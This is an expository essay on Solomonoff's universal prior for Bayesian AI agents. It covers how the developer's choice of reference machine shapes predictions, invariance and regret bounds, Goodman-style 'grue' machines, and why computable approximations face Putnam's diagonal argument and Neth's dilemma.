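# Choosing the prior of a Bayesian AI agent, and whether the choice can be defended

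## What a universal prior is and what its developer must choose

A Bayesian agent considers many hypotheses about its surroundings at once, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it makes observations. Probability theory determines how to revise them but not where they start, so before the first observation, someone has to supply a probability for every hypothesis the agent will ever consider. These starting probabilities are the agent's prior, and the agent's developer is whoever supplies them, either by writing them down or by designing the process that produces them.

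In the early 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for all prediction problems, based on the theory of computation. His prior and its relatives are called universal priors. They were meant to spare the developer from choosing a prior, but the developer must still choose at least the computer on which the agent measures how simple a hypothesis is.

### Learning by Bayes' rule

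Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible run of data. For the data that actually occurred, this number is the hypothesis's likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) · P(h) / P(D)

Here h is a hypothesis, D is the data, and P(D) is the sum of the products over all hypotheses. The result, P(h | D), is the posterior probability of h.

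Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits and has only two hypotheses, that every bit is 1 and that a fair coin produces the bits. Its developer gives the first a prior of 0.1. The agent then sees 1111.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of 1111 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit is 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Fair coin | 0.9 | 1/16 | 0.05625 | 0.36 |

To predict the next bit, the agent averages its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors: 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82 for another 1. If a different developer had given "every bit is 1" a prior of 0.001, that developer's agent would predict another 1 with probability 0.51 after the same four bits. After ten 1s in a row, the two agents predict another 1 with probabilities 0.996 and 0.75, so the gap is closing, but slowly.

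Some gaps do not close until they no longer matter. A third hypothesis is that the first twenty bits are 1 and all later bits are 0. It fits the first twenty observations as well as "every bit is 1" does, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors during those observations. There are infinitely many such hypotheses, one for each point at which the pattern might break, and only the prior can keep their probabilities low until that point is reached.

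The standard score for a predictor in this field is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so an outcome given probability 1/2 adds one bit and an outcome given probability 1/16 adds four. The losses over a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence. Regret is one predictor's total loss minus another's on the same data. In the example above, the first agent gave 1111 a probability of 0.15625, so its loss was 2.68 bits. A predictor certain of "every bit is 1" would have had no loss, so the agent's regret relative to that predictor is 2.68 bits.

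The agent's regret relative to a hypothesis with prior weight w never exceeds −log w, on any sequence of any length. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a two-line proof. The bound holds because the agent's probability for any sequence is a sum, and one of its terms is w times the probability under that hypothesis. A weight of 0.1 caps the regret at 3.3 bits, and a weight of 0.001 caps it at about 10. The choice of prior therefore sets, for each hypothesis, the most the agent can lose by not having relied on it from the start.

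### The problem of the priors

Many Bayesians hold the subjectivist view, which Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, that rationality requires coherent probabilities and updating by Bayes' rule but doesn't otherwise constrain the prior. The prior expresses the agent's assumptions about what sort of world it is in. Those assumptions will suit some worlds and fail in others, and nothing justifies them absolutely. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) want a stronger justification for the prior, but in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* they compare its role in induction to that of non-logical axioms in deduction. Like any rule of inference, Bayes' rule draws conclusions from the starting assumptions without checking them.

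An old way to choose a prior is the principle of indifference, which spreads probability equally over all possibilities when there is no reason to prefer one. But if every sequence of bits of a given length is equally probable, the next bit is 1 with probability one half whatever came before, so the agent never learns anything. As Lang presents Solomonoff's solution in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, the agent treats its history as the output of a computer program and applies the principle to the program instead of the history.

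### Solomonoff's definition

A Turing machine is an idealised computer: a finite table of rules that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, because its input can contain a description of that machine followed by that machine's own program. A Python interpreter with unlimited memory would be roughly equivalent. The literature on prediction uses monotone machines, which read their input and write their output from left to right and never erase an output bit. The developer picks one universal monotone machine, U, as the reference machine.

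Now feed U an endless series of fair coin tosses as its program. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. Since a particular program p of length |p| comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), the definition is a sum:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

The "minimal" condition prevents double counting by excluding any program if a shorter initial piece of it already makes the machine print x. The agent assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to x continuing with a 1.

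A toy machine shows the arithmetic. Say that exactly three minimal programs print something beginning with 101, one of them three bits long and two of them five bits long. Then M(101) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 6/32. If the three-bit program and one five-bit program go on to print a 1, while the other five-bit program never prints anything more, the agent predicts a 1 with probability 5/6 and a 0 with probability zero. The missing 1/6 is the probability that the output simply stops. (On a real universal machine infinitely many programs contribute, and no continuation gets zero.)

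M gives long regular sequences a much higher probability than coin tosses do. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) gives the example of a string of one hundred 1s. Tossing a coin for each digit produces this string with a probability of about 10^(−30), the same as any other string of that length. But if a twenty-bit program on the reference machine prints 1s for ever, M gives the string a probability of at least 2^(−20), about one in a million.

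An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a given reference machine. It is named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who arrived at the idea independently of Solomonoff and a little later. The shortest program for x supplies the largest term of the sum and largely determines the total. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, −log M(x) is at most the length of the shortest program, and falls below that length by at most twice its logarithm. For a string whose shortest program has a thousand bits, the gap is at most twenty bits. Advocates therefore describe M as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest one.

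This form came later than the idea. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, offered four models of induction, with heuristic arguments that three of them were equivalent and, by his own account, few rigorous results. In his earliest version, the weights sum to infinity, because every string of n bits gets weight 2^(−n) and so the strings of each length sum to one. Monotone machines avoid this problem. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin developed the rigorous framework. His dissertation, Levin (1971), *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, treats the universal prior as one member of a wider class of semi-computable measures.

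### The same prior as a weighted average

That wider class gives a second way to write M, which looks much more like the agent with two hypotheses. The hypotheses are all the lower-semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure assigns probabilities to strings, but x0 and x1 together may get less than x, and the shortfall is the chance that the sequence ends at x. It is lower-semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that converge to its values from below, though in general there is no way to tell how close the current estimate is. These are exactly the semimeasures that monotone machines produce when fed with coin tosses.

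The link between the two forms takes one step. Every working program for U has two parts, a name I(i) that picks out the i-th monotone machine and then a program for that machine. Coin tosses spell out the name with probability 2^(−|I(i)|), and the tosses that follow feed machine i. Grouping the sum by names gives

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|I(i)|) · ν_i(x), over all i

where ν_i(x) is the probability that machine i prints something beginning with x. This is a universal mixture: an average over every hypothesis in the class, in which the weight of a hypothesis depends on how short a name the reference machine has for it.

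Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the correspondence also holds in the other direction. For any positive weights that sum to at most one and that a program can approximate from below, some universal machine has names of exactly the lengths needed to reproduce those weights, though a hypothesis may need several names. Researchers already knew that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor, and the 2011 paper showed that they define the same set of priors, except at the empty string.

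Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, repaired a gap in that proof and sharpened the result. Every universal prior is a mixture over the same fixed list of hypotheses, with some computable set of weights. Choosing a reference machine is therefore equivalent to choosing prior weights, so a developer who picks only a programming language has still assigned a weight to each hypothesis on the list.

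The same prior can be written with different weights, because the list of hypotheses includes mixtures of its own members, and weight can move between a mixture and its parts without changing any prediction. Sterkenburg showed that every universal mixture can be written with weights that dominate all other weightings up to a constant, so this property does not single out any one mixture. Marcus Hutter had used the property to argue that weights of 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the hypothesis's index, are the best possible.

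The fair coin is not essential. In the same 2015 paper, Sterkenburg proved that any other computable source of random bits yields the same set of priors across all compatible universal machines, provided it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Solomonoff had supported his model by appeal to indifference, because programs of equal length are equally probable, and to Occam's razor, because shorter programs are more probable. Both features depend on the fair coin. Sterkenburg concludes that they are artefacts of one way of writing the definition, which undermines the two principles as support for it. Any prior over an infinite list of hypotheses must still give vanishingly small weight to those far enough down the list, and so favours the early entries over the distant tail, but the mathematics does not determine the order of the list.

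### What the developer fixes

The reference machine, or equivalently the weights, is the developer's most discussed choice. The developer has a lot of freedom in making it. For example, a developer who wants a favoured hypothesis to start with probability one half can give the machine that computes it the one-bit name 0 and begin all other names with 1. The resulting reference machine is still universal, and the resulting prior is still a universal prior.

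The developer must also choose the class of hypotheses. Universal priors cover what is computable in one sense or another, which is broad but still an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians are. The developer must also decide which sense of "computable" to use. The more natural class would be the ordinary computable probability measures, whose probabilities always sum to one. Levin's larger class has the technical advantage that a program can list all its members, and the mixture over them is itself a member.

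A universal prior is a prior over strings of bits, so the developer must also choose what the bits record. For a robot with a camera, the string might hold raw pixel values, or the labels that an image classifier attaches to each frame, at one frame a second or at thirty. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any induction problem can be expressed as predicting a sequence, but there are usually many ways to do this. Some changes of encoding are equivalent to changing the reference machine. For example, if the developer swaps all the 0s and 1s, the agent has exactly the prior over observations that it would have had from a reference machine that prints the opposite bits. Replacing pixels with labels, however, discards information and changes what the agent is predicting. The encoding also affects which hypotheses are short. Lang points out that a hypothesis has to reproduce the agent's own stream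 of observations, so it must describe the agent's position in time and space as well as the laws of the universe.

### The case for a universal prior, and two questions about it

People proposed universal priors as a solution, even though they leave so much to choose, because they limit an agent's total prediction error. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable source μ generates the sequence, the agent's expected squared errors, summed over all time, stay below K(μ) · (ln 2)/2, where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. For a source with a thousand-bit program, the bound is about 347. An agent that answered "one half" on a fully determined sequence would reach that total after about 1,400 predictions, and all its later predictions would have to be almost perfect. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose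 odd-numbered bits are random. The agent comes to predict the digits of π with near certainty and stays at one half on the rest.

One prior can therefore replace every computable prior with a bounded loss. Hutter and colleagues write that there was no theoretically sound way to assign priors before Solomonoff, and they take the fact that several definitions lead to the same object as a sign that it is objectively important. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, says more cautiously that the results "partially resolve" the old problem of finding a valid prior, with the caveat that the universal distribution is incomputable.

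The proof uses only one property of M, that it gives every hypothesis in the class some positive weight. All universal priors have that property, including the one with the rigged one-bit name, so the guarantee gives a developer no reason to choose one over another. Solomonoff knew that his prior depended on the machine. Gács and Vitányi rate this as the objection he handled most successfully, through the invariance theorem. By that theorem, changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. Sterkenburg reports that many still see this dependence as a main challenge to the theory.

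Whether the developer can defend the choice of a prior is a separate question from whether the agent can. The developer can appeal to things the agent has not seen, such as what the task is, what physics and statistics have found so far, and which programming languages people find natural. But this background knowledge was itself learned, so it may rest on assumptions of the same kind as the one in dispute.

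The agent is more limited than its developer in judging the prior. It may have a great deal of evidence, and it may be able to read its own source code and reason about the people who wrote it. But it computes every probability from its prior using Bayes' rule, including the probability that the prior was a good one. A developer might therefore have sound reasons for a prior that the agent cannot independently check, and an agent with a badly chosen prior might reason correctly from it and report that the prior is fine. If the agent acts on its predictions, a bad prior can have worse consequences than a few extra bits of log loss.

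## How far predictions depend on the reference machine

Two agents with the same data and the same rule for learning can make different predictions if their developers chose different reference machines. The proven limits on this difference are tight for an agent's total loss over a long run but loose for any single forecast.

### The regret bound and the invariance theorem

A mixture's regret relative to a hypothesis of weight w is, as already noted, at most −log w. In symbols, if the mixture gives the data x a probability of ξ(x) and the hypothesis gives them ν(x), then ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x), and taking minus logarithms turns this into a statement about losses:

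−log ξ(x) ≤ −log ν(x) − log w

The derivation does not depend on where the data came from. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that an adversary may pick the sequence. If the reference machine encodes the hypothesis in 20 bits, the regret is at most 20 bits.

On another machine the name may be longer. The invariance theorem limits how much longer. Suppose machine U imitates machine V whenever its program begins with a certain string of c bits. Any program for V then becomes a program for U once those c bits stand in front of it. Müller, in *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, gives the theorem with the translation cost written out:

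K_U(s) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(s)

K_U(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s on machine U, and K_U(V) is the length of the shortest string that makes U imitate machine V. These satisfy K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + K_U(V), and Müller proves the same inequality with a machine in place of s. A hypothesis that takes n bits to specify on V therefore takes at most n + c bits on U, where c = K_U(V), and switching from V to U raises the regret bound by at most c.

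The priors obey a matching limit. Random coin tosses spell out the c-bit string with probability 2^(−c), and from then on U behaves like V. Hence M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_V(x) for every x, where M_U and M_V are the two universal priors. The agent that uses U can never lose more than c bits beyond what the agent that uses V loses, on any data of any length. With a translation cost of 1,000 bits, the average disadvantage after a million observations is at most a thousandth of a bit per observation. (Translation in the other direction has its own cost, which may be very different.)

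For two ordinary programming languages, c is roughly the length of an interpreter for one written in the other. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) use LISP and Python as the example and warn that c may be large. They also note that the theorem doesn't apply to some universal machines. One such machine accepts another machine's program only as a row of ones, whose length encodes the program. It can imitate any other machine, but its programs are exponentially longer, so no constant bounds the difference. Solomonoff's construction avoids this problem because its input is the imitated machine's name followed by that machine's own program, unchanged.

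### What more data guarantee

Solomonoff's bound on total squared error, which holds for any computable source μ, has a consequence for the long run. A sum of infinitely many errors can stay finite only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities of μ, with probability one. When the source is deterministic the bound takes a simpler form. Rathmanner and Hutter give it as

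Σ (1 − M(next symbol | past)) ≤ K · ln 2

where the sum runs over all time steps and K is the complexity of the whole infinite sequence. If the sequence costs 20 bits on the agent's machine, the probability that the agent gives to wrong continuations adds up to at most 13.9 over all time. If it costs 40 bits, the limit is 27.7. The machine changes the size of the limit but not the fact that there is one.

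Two agents that both converge to the truth also converge to each other. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) derives this more directly from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. The theorem applies when two priors agree about which events have probability zero. Any two universal priors meet this condition because each is at least a fixed fraction of the other. With probability one, the largest disagreement between the two agents about any event therefore tends to zero as the data accumulate, even when events that involve the entire infinite future are included.

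The theorem holds "with probability one", which allows exceptions. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* constructs a universal prior, a computable source and a sequence that is random for that source by the strictest effective standard, such that the predictions never settle on the source's probabilities. Such sequences have total probability zero, so the exception matters more to the theory than to a developer. A more practical limit is that the theorem concerns the exact priors, which no computer can calculate. Neth shows that computable approximations to them may never agree.

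Even when an approximate predictor has a guarantee, changing machines weakens it severely. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a system trained to imitate one machine's mixture, with an average extra log loss of η, and tests it on sources drawn from another machine's prior. The upper limit on its average extra error is proportional to c + 4^c · η, where c here bounds the change in program length in either direction. If the imitation is exact, η is zero and only the modest first term remains. But 4^20 is about a trillion, so when c is 20 bits, the second term is small only if η is less than about a trillionth of a bit.

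### What "up to a constant" hides

The length of the program that translates between two machines depends on the machines and not on the data, so it matters whether we fix the machines or the data first. Sterkenburg distinguishes the two cases. If we fix both machines and let the sequence grow, the complexities per observation that they assign to it converge. If we fix the sequence and leave the choice of the second machine open, the ratio between the probabilities that the two machines give the sequence can take any value.

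In an extreme example from Müller, s is the result of a million fair coin tosses. On a simple, natural-looking machine, U_nice, there is almost certainly no short program for s, so U_nice gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its program is the single bit 0. If the program begins with 1, U_bad drops the 1 and runs the rest on U_nice. U_bad is universal, because it can do whatever U_nice can, and it gives s a probability above one half.

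The invariance theorem holds here because its additive constant can be any size. U_bad needs only one extra bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million to imitate U_bad, because its program must supply s.

If a predicting agent is built with the same trick and its first twenty observations match the start of s, it already favours the rest of s by about a million to one. If the data then depart from s, the agent drops the special hypothesis and predicts as the U_nice agent would. It has lost about one bit more than that agent, which is the most it can lose by comparison on any data. A developer who judged machines by worst-case regret alone would therefore have almost no grounds for rejecting U_bad.

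Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any finite string of observations and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, one can choose a universal description language that gives those hypotheses any desired relative lengths. This is because his framework counts any computable one-to-one assignment of finite strings to hypotheses as a universal language, and rearranging finitely many of the strings produces another such assignment. He adds that for any data and any continuation, there is a hypothesis consisting of the data followed by that continuation. So however much an agent has seen, some language makes any chosen continuation its favoured prediction. Muhlstein accepts that an agent can learn successfully with any of these languages. He concludes that all learning starts from an initial guess, and that we can measure how well it generalises only as an improvement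 on that guess.

Defenders of universal priors don't dispute the mathematics. Rathmanner and Hutter also concede that predictions depend on the reference machine, but call this a philosophical nuisance confined to pathological examples. A machine like U_bad must have information about the string it favours built in, like a computer with one long number wired into its hardware. Ebtekar and colleagues formalise this idea by proving that, up to a constant, a predictor can beat the universal mixture on some data only to the extent that its code contains information about those data.

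This answer is convincing for a million random bits, because nobody would arrive at U_bad by accident, and a developer who chose it would already need to have s. It is much weaker when the favoured continuation is easy to describe.

### A switch after 1,000 steps

Suppose a stream of bits is either 0 for ever, or 0 for 1,000 steps and then 1 for ever. On machine A, the shortest program for the first hypothesis is 20 bits long and the shortest for the second is 40. Machine B is the same as A except that it flips every output bit after the thousandth. The 20-bit program therefore prints 1,000 zeros and then ones on B, while the 40-bit program prints only zeros. So on B the first hypothesis needs 40 bits and the second needs 20.

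| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of "always 0" | 20 bits | 40 bits |
| Cost of "0 for 1,000 steps, then 1" | 40 bits | 20 bits |
| Odds on "always 0" before any data | 2^20 to 1 | 1 to 2^20 |
| Odds on "always 0" after 1,000 zeros | 2^20 to 1 | 1 to 2^20 |
| Probability that step 1,001 is 0 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |

Both hypotheses fit the first 1,000 zeros perfectly, so the odds never move. The agents make the same forecasts for 1,000 steps and then, with the same evidence in hand, make opposite ones with near certainty. (The table leaves out the rest of the mixture. A run of 1,000 zeros all but eliminates most rivals, such as the fair coin, and those that survive alter the forecast only if their names are about as short.)

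Every theorem above holds in this example. Whichever agent is wrong loses about 20 bits at step 1,001, discards the refuted hypothesis and predicts perfectly afterwards. If the stream is all zeros, the agent on machine B has a regret bound of 40 bits, enough for two mistakes of this severity. The bound limits the number of such mistakes but not when they occur. A loss of 20 bits is trivial when averaged over a million predictions, but the forecast for step 1,001 could be the only one that matters to someone who acts on it.

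Results about single predictions leave the same gap. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after n ones in a row, the universal prior assigns a probability of about 2^(−K(n)) to the next bit being 0, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. An agent with this prior therefore gives a break a slightly higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because the round number has a shorter description, though both probabilities are very small. But the formula holds only up to a constant factor, so it doesn't capture a difference like the one between A and B.

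The example is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman defined an object as "grue" if someone observes it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they predict different colours for the first emerald observed after t. If 0 stands for a green emerald, 1 stands for a blue one, and t falls just after the thousandth observation, the two generalisations become "always 0" and "0 for 1,000 steps, then 1".

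Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words one starts with. The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but so does the definition of "green" if one takes "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before t, green after) as basic: green is then grue before t and bleen after. Neth makes the corresponding point about machines. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, and one that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and several more lines. In a language with different primitive operations, the second program could be shorter. Neth calls the two kinds of machine "natural" and "gruesome", and argues that without a principled reason to prefer the natural kind, Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to predict another 0 after a long run of zeros. Convergence in the long run does not justify any particular prediction about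 the next observation.

A developer can end up with a prior that favors "grue" over "green" without choosing a strange machine. An agent on machine A whose sensors report "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue" will confidently expect the next emerald to be blue.

This case is harder to dismiss than Müller's because a very short program can turn A into B. It needs only the instruction to flip every bit after the thousandth, which might take 20 or 30 bits. A rule that excluded machines with a million random bits built in would not exclude B, so anyone looking for a "natural" machine has to make much finer distinctions.

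### When evidence does overcome the machine

Most disagreements between hypotheses are not like this, because the hypotheses usually give different probabilities to data that the agent is already seeing. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and on the agent's machine this hypothesis has a name 20 bits longer than the fair coin's. Each head shifts the evidence towards the biased coin by log(0.6/0.5), or 0.263 bits. Each tail shifts it back by 0.322 bits. The average gain per toss is

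0.6 · log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two coins. At 0.029 bits a toss, the biased coin needs about 690 tosses on average to make up a 20-bit handicap. Chance can delay this, and after 1,000 tosses about one run in six would still favour the fair coin.

The time needed depends on how different the hypotheses' predictions are:

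| True hypothesis, and the rival that starts ahead | Average evidence per observation | To overcome 20 bits | To overcome 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads, against a fair coin | 1 bit | 20 | 1,000 |
| 90% heads, against a fair coin | 0.53 bits | 38 | about 1,900 |
| 60% heads, against a fair coin | 0.029 bits | about 690 | about 34,000 |
| 51% heads, against a fair coin | 0.00029 bits | about 69,000 | about 3.5 million |
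| "Always 0", against a switch after step 1,000 | none before step 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 |

In the coin cases, waiting also does little harm. While the agent wrongly favours the fair coin, it forecasts heads with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the closer the two coins are in bias, the less the delay affects any one prediction. In the last row, a single observation is enough to settle the question, however large the handicap, but no amount of data before that observation helps to settle it.

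### Whether background knowledge makes the machine irrelevant

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the choice of reference machine is a problem only for short sequences, and that no realistic agent has to start from one. A developer can put everything already known in front of the new data, so that the agent predicts the continuation of a very long string, or can supply that knowledge as an extra input and measure the complexity of each hypothesis relative to it. Rathmanner and Hutter regard the two methods as nearly equivalent. If the background includes all of science, the string is long whatever the new problem is, and the machine should hardly affect the prediction.

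In one of their own examples, a stream repeats a single image whose shortest description takes a million bits. Before the first image, the limit on the agent's total future error is on the order of a million. After one image, it falls to a small constant, because describing the rest of the stream takes only an instruction to copy the image. By the same reasoning, a reference machine with the image built in would lose nearly all its advantage after every agent had seen the image once.

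The late switch is a harder test. Even if a complete scientific library precedes the 1,000 zeros, it may contain nothing that bears on whether this stream will change. In that case, "the library, then zeros for ever" and "the library, then 1,000 zeros, then ones" both fit all the data so far. The data don't change the relative odds each machine assigned to them, so the agents on A and B still disagree.

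More relevant background data help more. Suppose the background contains a thousand earlier streams of the same kind, all of which stayed at 0 past step 1,000. This refutes the hypothesis that such streams switch after 1,000 steps. To keep expecting a switch, the agent using B would need a hypothesis that treats the new stream as an exception, and B as described has no especially short program for one. Background data of this kind override a machine's unusual bias whenever they include cases where that bias would have led to wrong predictions.

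Even a long history of data does not rule out a machine whose bias begins where the data end. Let N be the length of the whole history, background included, and consider a machine that behaves like A but flips every bit after the Nth. Its predictions match A's up to that point and are the opposite of A's afterwards. Translating between the two machines takes little more than the number of bits needed to specify N, which grows only with the logarithm of N. For a typical N around a trillion, that is about 40 to 50 bits.

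The same arithmetic partly supports the reply. If translating programs between two machines takes c bits in one direction and c′ in the other, the odds of a break at any point under the two machines differ by a factor of at most 2^(c + c′). With 20 bits each way, that is 2^40. On a natural machine, the probability of a break after N zeros is about 2^(−K(N)), which for most numbers far beyond a trillion is much smaller than 2^(−40). An agent whose machine was only 20 bits each way from a natural one could not confidently expect a break at such a point, though it still might at a round number. So a long history does reduce the danger if the developer fixed the machine in advance and translating between it and a natural machine takes few bits. A long history gives no protection against machines in general, because after any history some machines, not much more complicated than the rest, lead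 to the opposite forecast.

Ebtekar and colleagues offer the newest form of the reply. They concede that the constants in the classical theory become large when the competitor is a specialised method that uses background information. They propose a reference machine with access to an unlimited store of data, which they compare to a snapshot of the World Wide Web. The store also holds interpreters for other languages, so a hypothesis that is short in any of those languages is longer on the reference machine only by the length of a pointer to the interpreter. They conclude that the original choice of machine is not a strong commitment.

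This does shrink the largest constants, since a pointer of a few dozen bits can replace an interpreter of a million, but the pointers' lengths still affect predictions. Suppose the store holds both A and B. If their pointers are equally long, the agent gives a 0 at step 1,001 a probability of one half. If A's pointer is ten bits shorter, the odds are about a thousand to one in favor of a 0, and if B's is, about a thousand to one against. The regret theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues holds up to a constant that depends on the underlying machine, and a ten-bit difference is well within that constant.

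A different response is to accept the dependence and limit what the theory claims. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as the normal practice in algorithmic information theory. Researchers treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant because they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. By that standard, the theory predicts that an agent who sees only zeros will come to expect zeros. It does not predict whether the bit after the thousandth zero will be another zero, because the answer differs between A and B. The agent still has to give a probability for that bit, and it can get one only from the machine it has.

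## What happens when the prior has to be computable

No one can build an agent that gets its probabilities from the universal prior itself, because no program computes that prior. Some of the programs that contribute to M(x) run for a very long time before they print anything, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that never will (a form of the halting problem). An agent can therefore only approximate M(x) from below, by running more programs for longer, without knowing how far below M(x) its estimate still is.

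Predictions are even harder to compute. The probability that the next bit after x is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of the two numbers rise at different rates, so their ratio can move in either direction. Sterkenburg, who credits the result to Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, proves that no program can approach these predictions steadily from below. The estimated ratio eventually converges to the right value, but an extra hour of computing may make the agent's forecast worse.

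A real agent therefore has to stop refining its estimate at some point and use the one it has. If a program determines when to stop, the whole agent is a computable predictor, and every computable predictor fails to learn some computable pattern.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument for this in 1963. His target was Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to devise a formal system of inductive logic. Putnam set two conditions for such a system: it should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. He showed that nothing can meet both. In the short version that Sterkenburg gives, we take any computable predictor and build a sequence against it:

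1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the first bit is 1.
2. If the answer is one half or less, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
3. Show the predictor the bits written so far, ask about the next bit, and apply the same rule.
4. Repeat step 3 for ever.

The sequence is computable, because a program that contains a copy of the predictor can generate it. But the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit at every step. A program that prints the sequence loses nothing, so the predictor's regret relative to that program grows without limit.

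Laplace's rule of succession, for example, puts the probability that the next bit is 1 at (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2). We write 0 if this probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The rule gives 1/2, 2/3, 2/4 and 3/5 for the first four bits, so we write 1010, and the sequence keeps alternating. This pattern is easy to continue, but after 1,000 bits Laplace's rule has lost about 1,005 bits, slightly more than the 1,000 it would have lost by predicting 1/2 every time.

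A predictor that also checked for alternation would learn this sequence quickly, but it would have its own diagonal sequence. The developer could add a program for that sequence to the agent's hypotheses, but the new predictor would have yet another diagonal sequence. As Ebtekar and colleagues concede, every computable predictor can suffer infinite regret against a rival that takes about the same time to compute. The exact universal prior avoids this problem only because nobody can carry out step 1 on it.

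The argument doesn't show that a predictor will do badly on the data it actually receives. Producing the diagonal sequence of a sophisticated predictor requires working out each of its predictions and then doing the opposite. Weather data is unlikely to follow such a sequence, but a competitor with a copy of the agent's code could produce one deliberately.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of universal priors cannot give both of their standard replies to the two main complaints at once. The first complaint is that predictions depend on the reference machine, and defenders reply that agents with different machines come to agree as data accumulate. The second is that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders reply that an agent can use a computable approximation.

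Universal priors agree about which events have probability zero, which is a condition of the convergence theorem, but computable priors need not. Every computable predictor has a diagonal sequence, in which each bit is one that the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor therefore gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n), and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Another computable predictor may give the same sequence a positive probability, and then nothing guarantees that the two will ever agree.

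Agents that use very crude approximations can disagree more as they see more data. For example, one agent divides its prior equally between a fair coin and "always 0", and another divides its prior equally between a fair coin and "1 and 0 alternate". The data are 101010 and so on. The first bit refutes "always 0", so the first agent predicts every later bit with probability one half. After ten bits, the second agent is 99.9% sure that the alternation will continue for ever, while the first still gives that a probability of zero. More data make the second agent surer and leave the first at zero. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises this example. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it also gives positive probability to their disagreement growing towards the maximum.

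Developers can end up in this position by applying one approximation method to two different reference machines, or two methods to the same machine. So even if everyone agreed on the right reference machine, the choice of approximation method could still make a permanent difference.

Neth claims only that convergence is not guaranteed. A defender could restore the guarantee by accepting only approximations that agree about what has probability zero. But every computable prior rules out some computable sequence, so all the accepted approximations would have to rule out the same ones, and universal priors were meant to avoid assumptions like that. A defender could also say that the agent's real prior is the universal one, and that the approximation is a tool for calculating its values. Neth doubts that a physical system can have a prior it cannot represent or act on. The doubt seems justified,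 since the agent's behaviour depends on the approximation and would be the same whatever ideal its developer had in mind.

### Cutting the sum short

The most direct approximation keeps Solomonoff's sum but limits its length. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, define it with three limits, a maximum program length L, a maximum number of steps s and a maximum output length n:

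M_{s,L,n}(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p of at most L bits that print something beginning with x within s steps

Strings longer than n get probability zero. With L = 20 there are about two million programs to run, and each extra bit doubles the number. As all three limits grow, the value rises to M(x).

This gives the defender a partial answer to Putnam and Neth, because the regret bound still holds for every hypothesis within the limits. If a 15-bit program prints the data within the limits, the agent's total loss is at most 15 bits. The agent's diagonal sequence doesn't violate the bound, because a program that generates it exceeds the limits by having to do all the agent's computation before it prints each bit. An agent with a large computing budget can therefore guarantee that it will not do much worse than any rival with a much smaller budget.

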